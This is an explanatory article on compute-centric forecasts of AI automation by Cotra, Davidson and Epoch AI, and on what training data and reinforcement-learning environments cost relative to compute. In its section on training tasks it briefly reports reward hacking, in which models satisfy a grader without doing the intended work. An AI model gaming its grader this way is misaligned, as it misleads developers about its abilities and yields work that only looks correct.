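# Data and environment costs in compute-based forecasts of AI automation: ignored, added as delays, or treated as substitutable inputs

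## What compute-centric forecasts leave out

Compute-centric forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will be able to do a given share of human work. It starts from how much computation goes into training the largest AI models, how fast that amount grows, and how much a model would need to do a given kind of work. Ajeya Cotra set the pattern in 2020 with her Bio Anchors report, which used comparisons with brains and evolution to guess how much computation human-level AI would require. Tom Davidson built on it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he asked how many years would pass between AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. Epoch AI, a research group, used a similar method in *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy.

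In both Davidson's and Epoch AI's forecasts, AI progress comes from more computation and better algorithms. Developers also need material for models to learn from, such as text, recordings of people at work, expert judgements and simulated offices in which models can practise. Finding or making this material takes money and time, but neither forecast has a variable for it. Both list the omission among their limitations. How much it distorts a forecast depends on whether the supply of material can grow as fast as computation.

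### Effective compute

In a training run, a developer passes data through a model and adjusts the model's parameters, which may number in the trillions, until its outputs improve. Forecasters measure the size of a run in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of them a single addition or multiplication. A raw count understates progress, because researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this. It is the product of three quantities:

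effective compute = spending on compute × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is measured relative to a base year. Davidson uses 2020, so if one FLOP with today's algorithms achieves what ten FLOP achieved in 2020, today's efficiency is 10.

Epoch AI prices compute by Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000 when *GATE* came out and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over a year, that is roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. A developer who spent $1 billion to run such chips for a year on a single model would get about 10²⁷ FLOP, or somewhat less because the money must also cover cooling, networking and staff. If algorithms had become twice as efficient since the base year, the run would amount to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. According to studies that Epoch AI cites, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given benchmark score every 9 to 16 months,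 which multiplies effective compute by between 1.7 and 2.5 a year with no extra spending.

Growth like this soon reaches factors of thousands, so forecasters measure it in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and four OOMs are a factor of 10,000.

### The threshold and the gap

An automation threshold is the effective compute at which a forecaster assumes AI can do a given work task that people do now. Davidson counts only cognitive tasks, which he defines as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. This includes a plumber's decision about how to stop a leak, but not turning the wrench. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. In his definition, AI can "readily" perform a task only if firms would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

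Tom Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI that can do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP, and training AI that can do 20% of them would take 10³² FLOP. The ratio between the two, here four orders of magnitude, is called the effective FLOP gap. He calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off successes such as automated driving could bring AI to 5%, and by 50% the economy might already look very different.

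The evidence for 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) is thin, as Davidson acknowledges. Part of it comes from comparing AI systems. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 300 times as much compute as training its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size, or about 5 OOMs, would take AI from doing a fifth of the work to doing all of it. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller estimate. Among humans, a brain 10% larger is associated with roughly 5 more IQ points. If AI models gained at the same rate, a model ten times larger would gain well over 100 points, and training it might take 100 times the compute, or 2 OOMs. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic. His overall range is 1 to 8 OOMs.

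These figures already reflect the availability of data indirectly. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* lists, among several reasons why AI might master some tasks long before others, that some tasks come with far more demonstrations and human feedback to train on. His shorter January 2023 post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, makes the same point. So a forecaster who widens the gap between early and late tasks because surgical records are scarce, and then adds a delay for collecting them, has counted the same obstacle twice.

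### From the gap to a number of years

Once the forecaster has a gap and a speed, the rest is division:

years to cross the gap = gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs gained per year

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simple example in which, with 2020 algorithms, a weaker AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and AI that can do everything takes 10³⁶, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. Effective compute is the product of these three quantities, so their growth rates add up to 110% a year. Crossing the gap then takes 12.6 years, which the report rounds to 13.

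Davidson's growth rates are continuous, so treating them as ordinary annual percentages gives a different answer. A quantity growing at a continuous rate g multiplies by e^(gt) over t years, so 110% means a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, every year. Dividing the rate by 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10) converts it to OOMs per year. Here, 1.1 ÷ 2.303 is about 0.478 OOMs per year, so six OOMs take about 12.6 years.

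If 30%, 40% and 40% were annual rates, effective compute would multiply by 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 2.55 a year and the crossing would take nearly 15 years. Adding the annual rates, as if they were continuous, would wrongly give a factor of 2.1 a year and a crossing time of more than 18 years under the same assumptions about AI.

The growth rate is also a forecast and may not stay constant. Cotra's best-guess growth rates imply 0.36 OOMs a year at first and 0.26 once spending on the largest run levels off at a fixed share of the economy. A gap of 4 OOMs would take 11 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower. Davidson expects about 0.7 OOMs a year, falling to 0.4, before counting any help AI gives to AI research. At his average of 0.5, the same gap would take 8 years, and his full range of gaps, from 1 to 8 OOMs, would take 2 to 16 years.

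The formula gives only a duration, so the forecaster must also specify when AI reaches the starting point to get a calendar date.

### Why compute is not enough

Training changes a model's parameters using either examples to imitate or graded attempts at a task. Language models learn much of what they know by imitating enormous quantities of text. For skills that text describes but does not demonstrate, developers increasingly use graded attempts, a method called reinforcement learning.

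Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter early in 2026, describe how this training works. The developer gives the model a prompt and a set of actions it may take, such as running code or clicking buttons. The model makes many attempts, and a grader, usually software, scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful strategies more likely. The environment is the setting in which the model acts (the files, the software, the state of a simulated application).

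Suppose a developer wants a model that can keep a sales team's customer records up to date. The developer needs a working copy of the customer database filled with realistic records, a long list of requests like those a manager might make, and a way to check that the right fields changed and the others did not. Training data and environments for surgery are much harder to supply. Textbooks describe operations, but a model that had to make a surgeon's decisions would need recordings of operations or a simulator realistic enough to practise on, along with surgeons willing to judge which of two choices was better.

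More compute does not create training data or environments. The learning signal in reinforcement learning comes from differences between attempts at the same problem, so a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails or always solves. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before they consider a problem worth using, and one would consider dropping a problem at a pass rate of around 70%. A developer who multiplies compute by ten but keeps the same set of problems gets more attempts at problems from which the model has less and less to learn. Some of the extra compute does help, since a problem that the model never solves in 64 attempts may yield a success in 640. Compute can substitute for data up to a point, and much of the disagreement is about where that point lies.

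Epoch AI defends leaving data out on the grounds that few factors rival compute, adjusted for better algorithms, in predicting AI progress at scale. The record favours this view, but it comes largely from a period when developers could increase their data along with their compute because the text already existed. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 result on how to divide a training budget between model size and data, doubling a model's size calls for doubling the number of data points. Each data point then takes twice as much compute to process, so the run needs four times the compute. A 10,000-fold increase in compute therefore calls for about 100 times the data, or less if part of the increase comes from better algorithms rather than physical compute. The web could meet that kind of demand for general text, but no comparable stock exists of graded expense reports, let alone graded operations.

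Skills may carry over from one kind of work to another, so a model that has practised on software might need very little practice in an office. If transfer were strong enough, data would stop mattering for most work. The interviews give only anecdotal evidence, which suggests that transfer is weaker than that. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics problems are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Demand is also growing for environments that imitate office software, which suggests that practice on code and mathematics has not been enough.

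### Training tasks and work tasks

People in the industry call each of these practice problems a "task", which is easily confused with the tasks that economists count. A training task is a problem with a prompt and a grader, on which a model practises. A work task is a piece of human work that AI may come to do, such as reporting revenue by region every month. A training task for that work might be "Create a pivot table showing revenue by region from this dataset", with a reference answer for comparison. A model might need hundreds of similar training tasks, with different data and different traps, before anyone could trust it with the monthly report. One simulated spreadsheet program can hold hundreds of training tasks, whereas coding environments often contain just one each.

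Thresholds and gaps concern work tasks, while developers buy and build training tasks. To connect them, a forecaster has to assume how many training tasks a work task requires, and a model that succeeds at the training tasks may still fail at the work task. Models sometimes satisfy a grader without doing what it was meant to check, which is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees named it as their main worry about quality. Even without reward hacking, a model can pass a training task and still do poor work, since code that passes its tests may be badly designed.

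### Three treatments and a running example

Forecasters can leave data out and let the compute threshold alone determine the date of automation. They can also add a lag for each domain (a group of work tasks that need the same kind of data), so that AI does the work only some time after compute passes the domain's threshold. Or they can treat data as a separate input that compute can partly replace.

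An invented example can be used to compare the three treatments of data and environment costs. In year 0, AI can do 20% of work tasks. The effective FLOP gap is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), effective compute in the largest training run grows by 1 OOM a year, and the forecaster ignores data. The full-automation date, the first date at which AI can do every work task in the count, therefore falls at the end of year 4. If the compute thresholds for automating tasks lie evenly along the gap on a logarithmic scale, as Epoch AI assumes in *GATE*, AI gains 20 percentage points a year: 40% after one year, 60% after two and 80% after three.

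The gap in this example is Davidson's best guess. The speed is a round number, twice the average in his 8-year calculation. It is within the range he gave in a January 2023 post, where he expected effective compute to rise more than fivefold a year (0.7 OOMs) during the crossing, with a hundredfold possible. The four-year figure assumes that the examples, environments and graders for every domain, surgery as well as sales, are ready on the day compute passes its threshold.

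## When a model has no data variable

Few forecasters state that every domain's data will be ready on the day compute passes its threshold, so readers have to infer a model's assumptions from the rule that turns effective compute into automated work and the evidence used to set the numbers in that rule. Models without a data variable often account for data indirectly. The builders may expect data to grow along with compute, or they may have raised the compute thresholds to allow for slow feedback. Their definition of automation may leave time for some preparation, or the trend they extend may already include years of improvement in data. These assumptions fail under different conditions, and one model can rely on several of them.

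### How compute becomes automated work

Epoch AI's rule in *GATE* is the easiest to write out. It needs three numbers: the share of tasks that AI can do at the start (f₀), the effective compute at which AI can do every task (T), and the gap (Δ), which is how many OOMs below T the share begins to rise. While effective compute C lies inside the gap,

share of tasks = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) ÷ Δ

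Below the gap the share stays at f₀, and above T it is 100%.

In the default settings, AI can initially automate 10% of tasks and T is 10^36.5 FLOP. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10.8 OOMs below T. Epoch AI sets the gap at 55% of that distance, or about 5.9 OOMs, so the share of tasks AI can automate starts to rise at roughly 10^30.6 FLOP. A developer who reached 10^33.5 FLOP, about halfway across the gap, could automate about 55% of tasks.

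The formula does not account for how much data is available for a task. Epoch AI ranks tasks by complexity alone, so two equally complex tasks become automatable on the same day, even if one is fixing software bugs and the other is planning an operation. Changes in investment can move the whole sequence earlier or later but cannot change its order, so the model cannot represent companies starting with the domains where data is cheapest.

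Effective compute in the formula also includes run-time computation, which a trained model uses to work on a task for longer. By default, 2 OOMs of extra run-time computation can replace 1 OOM of training. Epoch AI caps the extra computation at 5 OOMs, so a developer can automate tasks that require up to 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than the largest training run provides. Epoch AI's model doesn't require any further data for those tasks either.

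When Epoch AI announced *GATE*, it wrote that the world could build up enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even if research into chips and algorithms brought only modest returns. It also said it assumes any task eventually becomes automatable with enough compute and innovation. GATE's documentation describes the results as forecasts conditional on AI improving only through more computation and better algorithms, not as Epoch AI's own predictions. This caution is warranted because, with the default settings, the simulated economy immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, which Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic.

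Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind his report, has the same kind of rule, and in it AI also speeds up the research that improves AI. With his best-guess settings in 2023, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks by about 2036 and all of them by about 2040. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, an unsigned set of slides on his framework, estimates that effective compute in the largest training run grew by about 1 OOM a year in the previous decade: 0.5 from higher spending, 0.1 from cheaper computation and 0.4 from better algorithms. Between the 20% and 100% levels, the slides put growth at 1.3 OOMs a year, with 0.8 from algorithms, because AI would by then be doing some of the research. At that rate, the median gap of 3.5 OOMs takes about three years to cross, and more extreme cases take from half a year to 16 years.

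None of those components is data. The first limitation listed in the slides is "Ignores data/environment", and the list also includes the assumption that there is no lag between developing AI and deploying it. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh also modeled the transition to advanced AI in 2024. Epoch AI describes its own rule as similar to theirs, and says that their model, Davidson's and its own share the core assumption that AI systems trained with more compute can automate more complex tasks.

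### Data that grows in step with compute

Forecasts of this kind rely on scaling laws, simple functions that predict an AI model's performance from a few of its broad properties. The appendix to *GATE* includes the number of parameters and the number of training examples among these properties. Scaling laws therefore account for data, but forecasts can omit it because a developer who follows the Chinchilla rule increases model size and data together, so compute alone can represent both. A forecast that projects only compute assumes that developers will keep finding the additional examples.

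The Chinchilla rule also implies roughly how fast the data supply would have to grow. In the running example, effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year for four years. If 0.6 OOMs of this comes from physical compute and 0.4 from algorithms, as in the decade that the slides describe, physical compute rises by 2.4 OOMs in total, or about 250-fold. The data requirement rises with the square root of that, about 16-fold, so the supply has to double every year. This figure is only a guide, because the rule describes training on text, and forecasters have no equally well-established rule for the number of practice problems that reinforcement learning needs.

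Whether a domain can keep up depends on where its data comes from. A company with 1,000 graded expense reports can have 16,000 in four years if it pays enough graders. Hospitals cannot perform 16 times as many operations, but they can record a larger share of them. If they record one operation in 100 today, they could record 16 times as many. If they already record one in five, the number of recordings can grow little more than fivefold, however much compute developers buy.

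In the limitations section of *GATE*, Epoch AI warns that leaving out data could make automation dates too optimistic, because scarce or poor data may hold AI back even when compute is abundant. It cites projections that developers will exhaust the stock of public text, and notes that data can be especially expensive to gather for complex work that requires a body or physical experiments. The model is also optimistic about physical work because it assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, when in practice it would probably need robots.

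Epoch AI does not estimate how large the error is. It leaves whether data would noticeably slow automation to future work, and suggests adding data as a complementary input, which would make extra compute worth less when data is short. The assumption is safer in domains where money or software can produce new data quickly than in those where data is a by-product of something that grows slowly, such as the number of operations.

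### Data needs inside the threshold

A forecaster can also allow for scarce data by raising the amount of compute that a task requires. Cotra's report does this through horizon length, the amount of experience a model must process before the developer can tell whether a change to the model helped. Feedback comes almost at once when a model predicts the next word of a text, but may come only at the end of a project that it manages.

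A model with no data variable can still add many years to its forecast to account for poor feedback. In Cotra's framework, training compute rises in proportion to horizon length, so moving from feedback after one second to feedback after one year multiplies the compute requirement by about 31.5 million (the number of seconds in a year), or about 7.5 OOMs. That adds seven and a half years at the running example's 1 OOM a year, and 21 to 29 years at Cotra's own growth rates of 0.26 to 0.36 OOMs a year.

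Later models inherit some of that allowance. Epoch AI takes its default threshold for full automation, 10^36.5 FLOP, from Cotra's estimates, along with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. Davidson's 10³⁶ is also in line with her report. Because these models all draw on the same source, their agreement on the threshold is weak evidence that it is right. Adding a delay for slow feedback to one of these figures could also count some of the same difficulty twice.

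Horizon length accounts only for obstacles that compute can overcome. If a model can practise in a simulated company, a year of simulated business may take a few hours of computing, so compute can make up for slow feedback. But a developer who needs to know whether patients were still healthy a year after an operation has to wait a year, and someone has to follow up the patients.

A threshold is a poor way to represent that kind of wait, because the length of the delay then depends on how fast compute grows. Suppose hospitals need three years to assemble usable surgical records. In the running example, where compute grows by 1 OOM a year, a forecaster could represent this by raising the threshold for surgery by 3 OOMs. If compute grew by 2 OOMs a year instead, the increase would delay automation by only a year and a half, although the hospitals would still need three years. The forecaster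 would have to reset the threshold whenever the growth rate changed, or state the lag separately.

Even when compute is the right unit, the forecaster has to choose which tasks' thresholds to raise. Davidson notes that reinforcement learning seems to need several orders of magnitude more compute than training a language model of similar size. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing *StarCraft II*, and GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, each had just under 120 million parameters. GPT-1 took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and AlphaStar about 2 × 10²³, roughly 20,000 times as much. A forecaster who concluded that the last tasks to be automated would need training like AlphaStar's might want to raise the thresholds for those tasks only.

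Users of the Full Takeoff Model cannot set each threshold separately without changing its code. They choose the threshold for 100% of tasks and the size of the gap between it and the threshold for 20%, and the code derives the other thresholds. It divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale and places the threshold for 50% of tasks four steps below the top, 10% eight and a half steps below, and 5% nine and a half. A wider gap lengthens every step, so it also moves the 10% and 5% thresholds further below the 20% threshold.

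A critic of the model worked out the effect of raising the top threshold from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and widening the gap from 4 to 7 OOMs, which leaves the threshold for 20% of tasks unchanged. The critic also rewrote the rule so that thresholds below 20% would not depend on the gap. The table gives the thresholds in each case as powers of ten.

| Share of cognitive tasks | Davidson's best guess | Top raised, original code | Top raised, critic's code |
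|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 39 | 39 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35 | 36.7 |
| 20% | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |

In the original code, raising the threshold for the hardest tasks also lowers the threshold for 5% of tasks by about 1 OOM, although nobody has learned anything new about those easier tasks. This changes the forecast because Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, and that spending on AI then accelerates. The wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier, and the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks grows from about 3.5 years at Davidson's best guess to about 8.6 years. Under the critic's code, it takes 11 years.

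Davidson replies that if tasks lie close together above 20%, they probably lie close together below it too, so the two parts of the range should move together. That is reasonable if the gap is wide because human work varies widely in general, but it applies poorly to data scarcity, which can affect surgery without affecting email sorting. A forecaster who raises the top threshold because surgical data is scarce should therefore hold the lower ones fixed.

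Widening the gap while leaving the top threshold alone causes a different problem, because it moves the model's date for full automation earlier. With the top threshold at 10³⁶ and a gap of 7 OOMs, the threshold for 20% of tasks drops from 10³² to 10²⁹, so AI starts contributing to research much sooner. Davidson draws the general lesson that, for a given final threshold, a slower takeoff means AI able to do everything arrives sooner. Applied to data, this would mean that scarce data for the hardest tasks speeds up full automation.

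The critic objects that whatever widens the gap may also change other parts of the model. For instance, if AI struggles with the later tasks, its output on the tasks it can do may be a worse substitute for the remaining human work. When the critic widened the gap to 7 OOMs and also changed two other settings, the full-automation date came later. The critic lowered the cross-task elasticity in research (how easily the output of one work task replaces that of another) from about 0.67 to 0.44, and removed the option of trading training compute for run-time compute. This result depends on particular settings and shows only that the sign of the effect can flip. The critic also describes a world in which AI automates the easy tasks, a shortage of good data holds up the rest, and disappointed investors cut their spending. Full automation could then come late even if its compute threshold were low.

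### Time for preparation inside a definition

Davidson's definition of "readily" in the *Takeoff speeds report* allows up to a year for adjustments, which covers some of the delay between an AI becoming capable and being used. The AI does not yet count as able to perform a task if people would first have to do a great deal of work to reorganise the job and generate suitable inputs.

The full-automation date in such a forecast can therefore be up to a year earlier than the date AI actually does the work, or more if organisations have other priorities. In the running example, AI can do every work task at the end of year 4. If "can" means "can readily", in Davidson's sense, then even firms that hurry might not finish the last adjustments until the end of year 5. A forecaster has to add that time to get the date of actual use, but not to get the date on which AI becomes able to do the work, because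 the definition already allows for it.

Whether the year of adjustment covers data work depends on the kind of work. Connecting a model to a company's records and writing instructions for it are clearly the sort of adjustment Davidson has in mind. The definition does not settle whether ten months spent recording a hospital's operations, so that a developer could train a better model, would also count. If the recording took three years, the AI could not readily do the work. Davidson's model could represent this only with a higher compute threshold, but the delay would then shrink whenever compute grew faster.

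The one-year allowance for adjusting to each task hardly matters in the slides' conservative case, where AI takes 16 years to go from 20% of tasks to all of them. In their aggressive case AI does this in half a year, so the allowance for a single task is twice as long as the whole takeoff. Such a result describes what AI could do, and would be little guide to when the economy changed. Davidson similarly distinguishes the takeoff of AI capabilities from the takeoff of their impact, and warns that his figures for impact leave out various possible delays.

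### Data improvements inside a trend

A forecaster who extends a past trend also extends whatever produced it, including better data. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applied this point to reinforcement learning in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He was answering people who thought that AI companies had been training on poor environments and that progress would jump once they obtained good ones. Greenblatt agreed that better environments would matter a great deal over the following year or two. But he did not expect them to push progress above its trend, because he thought that companies had already made a substantial part of their progress in late 2024 and 2025 by acquiring better environments.

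Greenblatt reasons that a steady trend consists of many separate advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Without these advances the trend would have slowed, so the next one is needed just to keep it going. But he also counts perhaps two large breaks in the trend in about 20 years, or roughly one a decade. These are the arrival of large-scale deep learning and, less certainly, the scaling up of models trained to predict text.

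The same argument applies to adding a delay for data. If companies had to build environments, hire experts and discard bad training tasks throughout the years that produced the trend, then the trend already reflects the time this took, and adding it again would make the forecast too slow. An additional delay is justified only if these difficulties become greater than they were in the past.

Data improvements can also enter the trend through algorithmic efficiency. Better training data can reduce the compute needed for a given score, as a better algorithm does, so gains that came from data may be counted as algorithmic. Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab studied algorithmic advances, and he described the study in a guest post for Epoch AI. They could not hold training data exactly constant, so they compared successive models within the same family, hypothesizing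 that this was as close as they could get to controlling for differences in data.

Some of the growth in effective compute that forecasters project may therefore be growth in data quality. In *GATE*, software efficiency initially grows by 70% a year in return for research spending of about $5 billion a year, which Epoch AI estimates from 50,000 researchers paid $100,000 each and which includes nothing for data. If better data contributed to the 70%, the simulation includes the benefit of that data but not its cost, for as long as the research spending continues.

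Greenblatt's argument depends on the future resembling the past in two respects. First, the supply of data must keep improving fast enough relative to compute. Suppose that 0.2 of the 1 OOM a year in the running example came from better data and environments, an invented figure because nobody has measured the contribution. If those improvements stopped, effective compute would grow by 0.8 OOMs a year, and the 4-OOM gap would take five years to cross instead of four. If they continued at half their former pace, it would take about four years and five months.

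Greenblatt considered whether companies had only recently turned to environments, or whether environments took a long time to build. He argued that any extra effort on environments would come from other projects that were nearly as useful, so the trend would probably continue. This is persuasive as long as companies have several good ways to spend the next dollar, but less so if environments become their only constraint, because effort moved elsewhere would then achieve little.

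Greenblatt's own discussion suggests that environments could fall behind. In a comment on the post, he wrote that companies would find it hard to scale up spending on environments effectively in a short time, whereas an industrial process already exists for buying more compute. He also expects improvements in data generation to carry over less well than other algorithmic improvements to models several years ahead. Companies would then have to repeat some of this progress for each new generation of models as the old environments became obsolete. A breakthrough could have the opposite effect, especially if AI learned to build its own environments, but Greenblatt expected any such effect to appear gradually.

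Second, new domains must resemble the one in which the trend arose. Greenblatt was writing mainly about software engineering, and the trend he projected concerns self-contained, easily verified tasks. Programmers had already put huge amounts of code online, much of it with tests that a computer can run, and the people who build AI are programmers themselves and can judge the results. Few other domains have all these advantages. Hospital administrators do not publish their work, and no program can check whether a manager handled a complaint well.

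Greenblatt expects progress to be uneven even within software. He notes that it is harder to grade whether code is clean and easy to understand than whether it passes its tests, and predicts that AI's performance on easily verified tasks will outpace its usefulness in practice. He also doubts that better methods for checking mathematical proofs would help much with software engineering. If checking methods transfer poorly between two fields this formal, forecasters have little reason to expect them to transfer easily from software to nursing.

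His argument therefore supports leaving out extra delays for software over the next few years. It gives much weaker support to leaving data out of a model of the whole economy, because the last domain to be automated sets the full-automation date. In the running example, software engineering might follow its trend and pass the final threshold at the end of year 4, while clinical work still lacks the graded examples that developers began to collect only in year 3. In that case, the software trend can't be used to estimate how long the clinical work will take.

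## What training data and environments cost

To include data explicitly, a forecaster needs the ratio of spending on data to spending on compute and the rate at which the data supply can grow. AI companies publish neither. Forecasters can estimate the ratio by comparing the price of one training task with the cost of the compute a developer uses on it, or by comparing total data and compute budgets. Published estimates of the ratio range from about 1% to more than 300%, mostly because people divide by different amounts of compute.

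### Compute for one training task

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and AI companies charge their customers by the token. The compute that a developer uses on a training task can therefore be priced as follows:

compute per training task = tokens per attempt × price per token × attempts per run × number of runs

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu worked through this calculation in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (August 2025; RL is reinforcement learning). They write for Mechanize, a company that builds and sells environments, and their essay ends with a job notice for engineers to build more. Mechanize gains if developers conclude that they should pay more for training tasks.

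They priced the computation at $15 per million tokens, the rate xAI charged for the output of its Grok 4 model, reasoning that a developer who uses chips for training gives up the chance to sell the same computation to customers. They started from about 20,000 tokens per attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems. In their experience the newest training tasks already needed about 100,000, and Epoch AI had observed fivefold growth per year, so they projected 500,000 within a year. They took the figure of 64 attempts from the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and assumed that developers use each training task in five runs.

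- 500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per attempt
- $7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per run
- $480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the life of the training task

With the 100,000 tokens typical in August 2025, the five runs together also cost $480, which is presumably why Erdil and colleagues thought spending much less than $500 on a training task was already inefficient. They expected developers' spending per task to rise about fivefold within about a year, to a few thousand dollars.

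They argue that data and compute are complements, so a developer who runs $2,400 of compute on a $100 training task wastes most of the compute. This is a good reason to avoid very cheap training tasks, but it does not show that developers should spend similar amounts on tasks and compute. If a $300 training task teaches a model nearly as much as a $3,000 one, the developer should buy the cheaper one, even when spending $2,400 on compute to train on it. The best ratio depends on prices and on how easily compute replaces data (the elasticity ε).

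Greenblatt put the compute for a hard software engineering task much lower, at $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. A commenter on his post pointed out that Mechanize's 320 attempts (64 in each of five runs) fall within that range, so the two sides disagree only about the cost of an attempt. Greenblatt argued that his figure is lower because companies also train on many smaller problems, which require far fewer output tokens, and because the prices outside customers pay can easily be three times the company's compute cost. He conceded that the gap narrows for the hardest software problems.

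Both objections greatly reduce Mechanize's $2,400. Dividing it by three gives $800, and using 100,000 tokens instead of 500,000 brings it down to $160. Later evidence suggests the markup can be even larger. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, a ratio of almost seven. A year earlier the ratio was close to one. Anthropic's revenue includes more than sales by the token, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the markup on those sales.

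A developer deciding how much to pay for a training task should include the markup, because it gives up that revenue when it uses compute for training instead of serving customers. Anthropic says in its filing that customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute. A forecaster comparing data budgets with compute budgets should remove the markup and use what the company paid for the compute, because that is how compute appears in its accounts.

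### Prices of training tasks and environments

Several of the 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed agreed that training tasks sell for $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Contracts between developers and suppliers are often worth six or seven figures per quarter.

The chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis reported that a replica of a website, used as a training environment, costs about $20,000. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as the workplace messaging service Slack. Since one simulated application can support hundreds of training tasks, the replica's cost per task may be modest. Spread over 200 tasks, a $20,000 replica adds $100 to each task, and a $300,000 replica adds $1,500, which is more than many of the tasks themselves cost.

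Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, which is roughly what a supplier would earn by selling the same environment to four or five laboratories. The right cost to use in a forecast therefore depends on whose spending is being counted. One laboratory may pay a fifth of the supplier's revenue from an environment, but a model that represents the whole industry as a single developer, as many economic simulations do, should count the full amount once.

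Market prices also miss the work that AI companies do themselves. One founder described "substantially more in-housing" as these companies build up their own data teams, which saves them the supplier's profit margin and keeps their training priorities confidential. The cost of those teams appears under salaries. AI companies also have partnerships with companies that make the original software, such as Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. Barber and Denain think it likely that such partners often help create environments or training tasks, but the terms are not public.

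Mechanize's forecast of a few thousand dollars per training task was for around August 2026. Barber and Denain published what appears to be the latest broad survey of prices early in 2026, roughly halfway through the forecast period. The geometric midpoint of their range is about $630, a fifth of the $3,000 that "a few thousand" might mean. Only the most expensive tasks had reached the forecast level. Greenblatt had replied to Mechanize that the forecast probably overstated average spending by a factor of ten or more. Based on the survey alone, the factor would be closer to five, but the survey covers tasks that people buy, and the average would be lower if it included cheap ones that developers generate for themselves.

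Prices may have risen since. Jerry Wu, chief executive of Halluminate, which sells simulated environments for financial work, estimates that environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving the best models, according to an autumn 2026 report in the business magazine Inc. Russia. If prices rose at the same rate, the middle of the range would have reached $1,100 to $1,400 by August, still short of a few thousand dollars, although exclusive purchases could easily have exceeded that. The forecast was probably right about the training tasks that laboratories value most and too high for the typical task.

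### Comparing whole budgets

In September 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026, about $19 billion. The environment spending would be about 5% of the compute spending, though they acknowledge that Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI.

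Two different OpenAI figures are both about $19 billion. One is the projection from internal forecasts, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, that training costs would rise from over $9 billion in 2025 to as much as $19 billion in 2026. The other, reported in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), is OpenAI's audited spending on all research and development in 2025. That normally includes researchers' pay, so it is not a measure of compute. The projection may be out of date. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, according to Epoch AI, three times as much as in 2025.

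Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's filing that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had discussed spending $1 billion a year on environments, which would be about 8% of its compute spending at that rate, but it may have spent much less. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, a market analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and expects laboratories' spending on environments to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If "tens of millions" means $50 million, Anthropic would spend $150 million to $250 million in 2026, or 1% to 2% of this compute spending. The estimate leaves out environments that Anthropic builds itself.

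OpenAI's data spending also looks small next to its compute spending. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a leaked forecast in which acquiring training data costs $500 million for one year, and the cost is expected to fall. It is unclear which year's plans the figure comes from. It would be about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute, but under 3% of the $19 billion projected for 2026.

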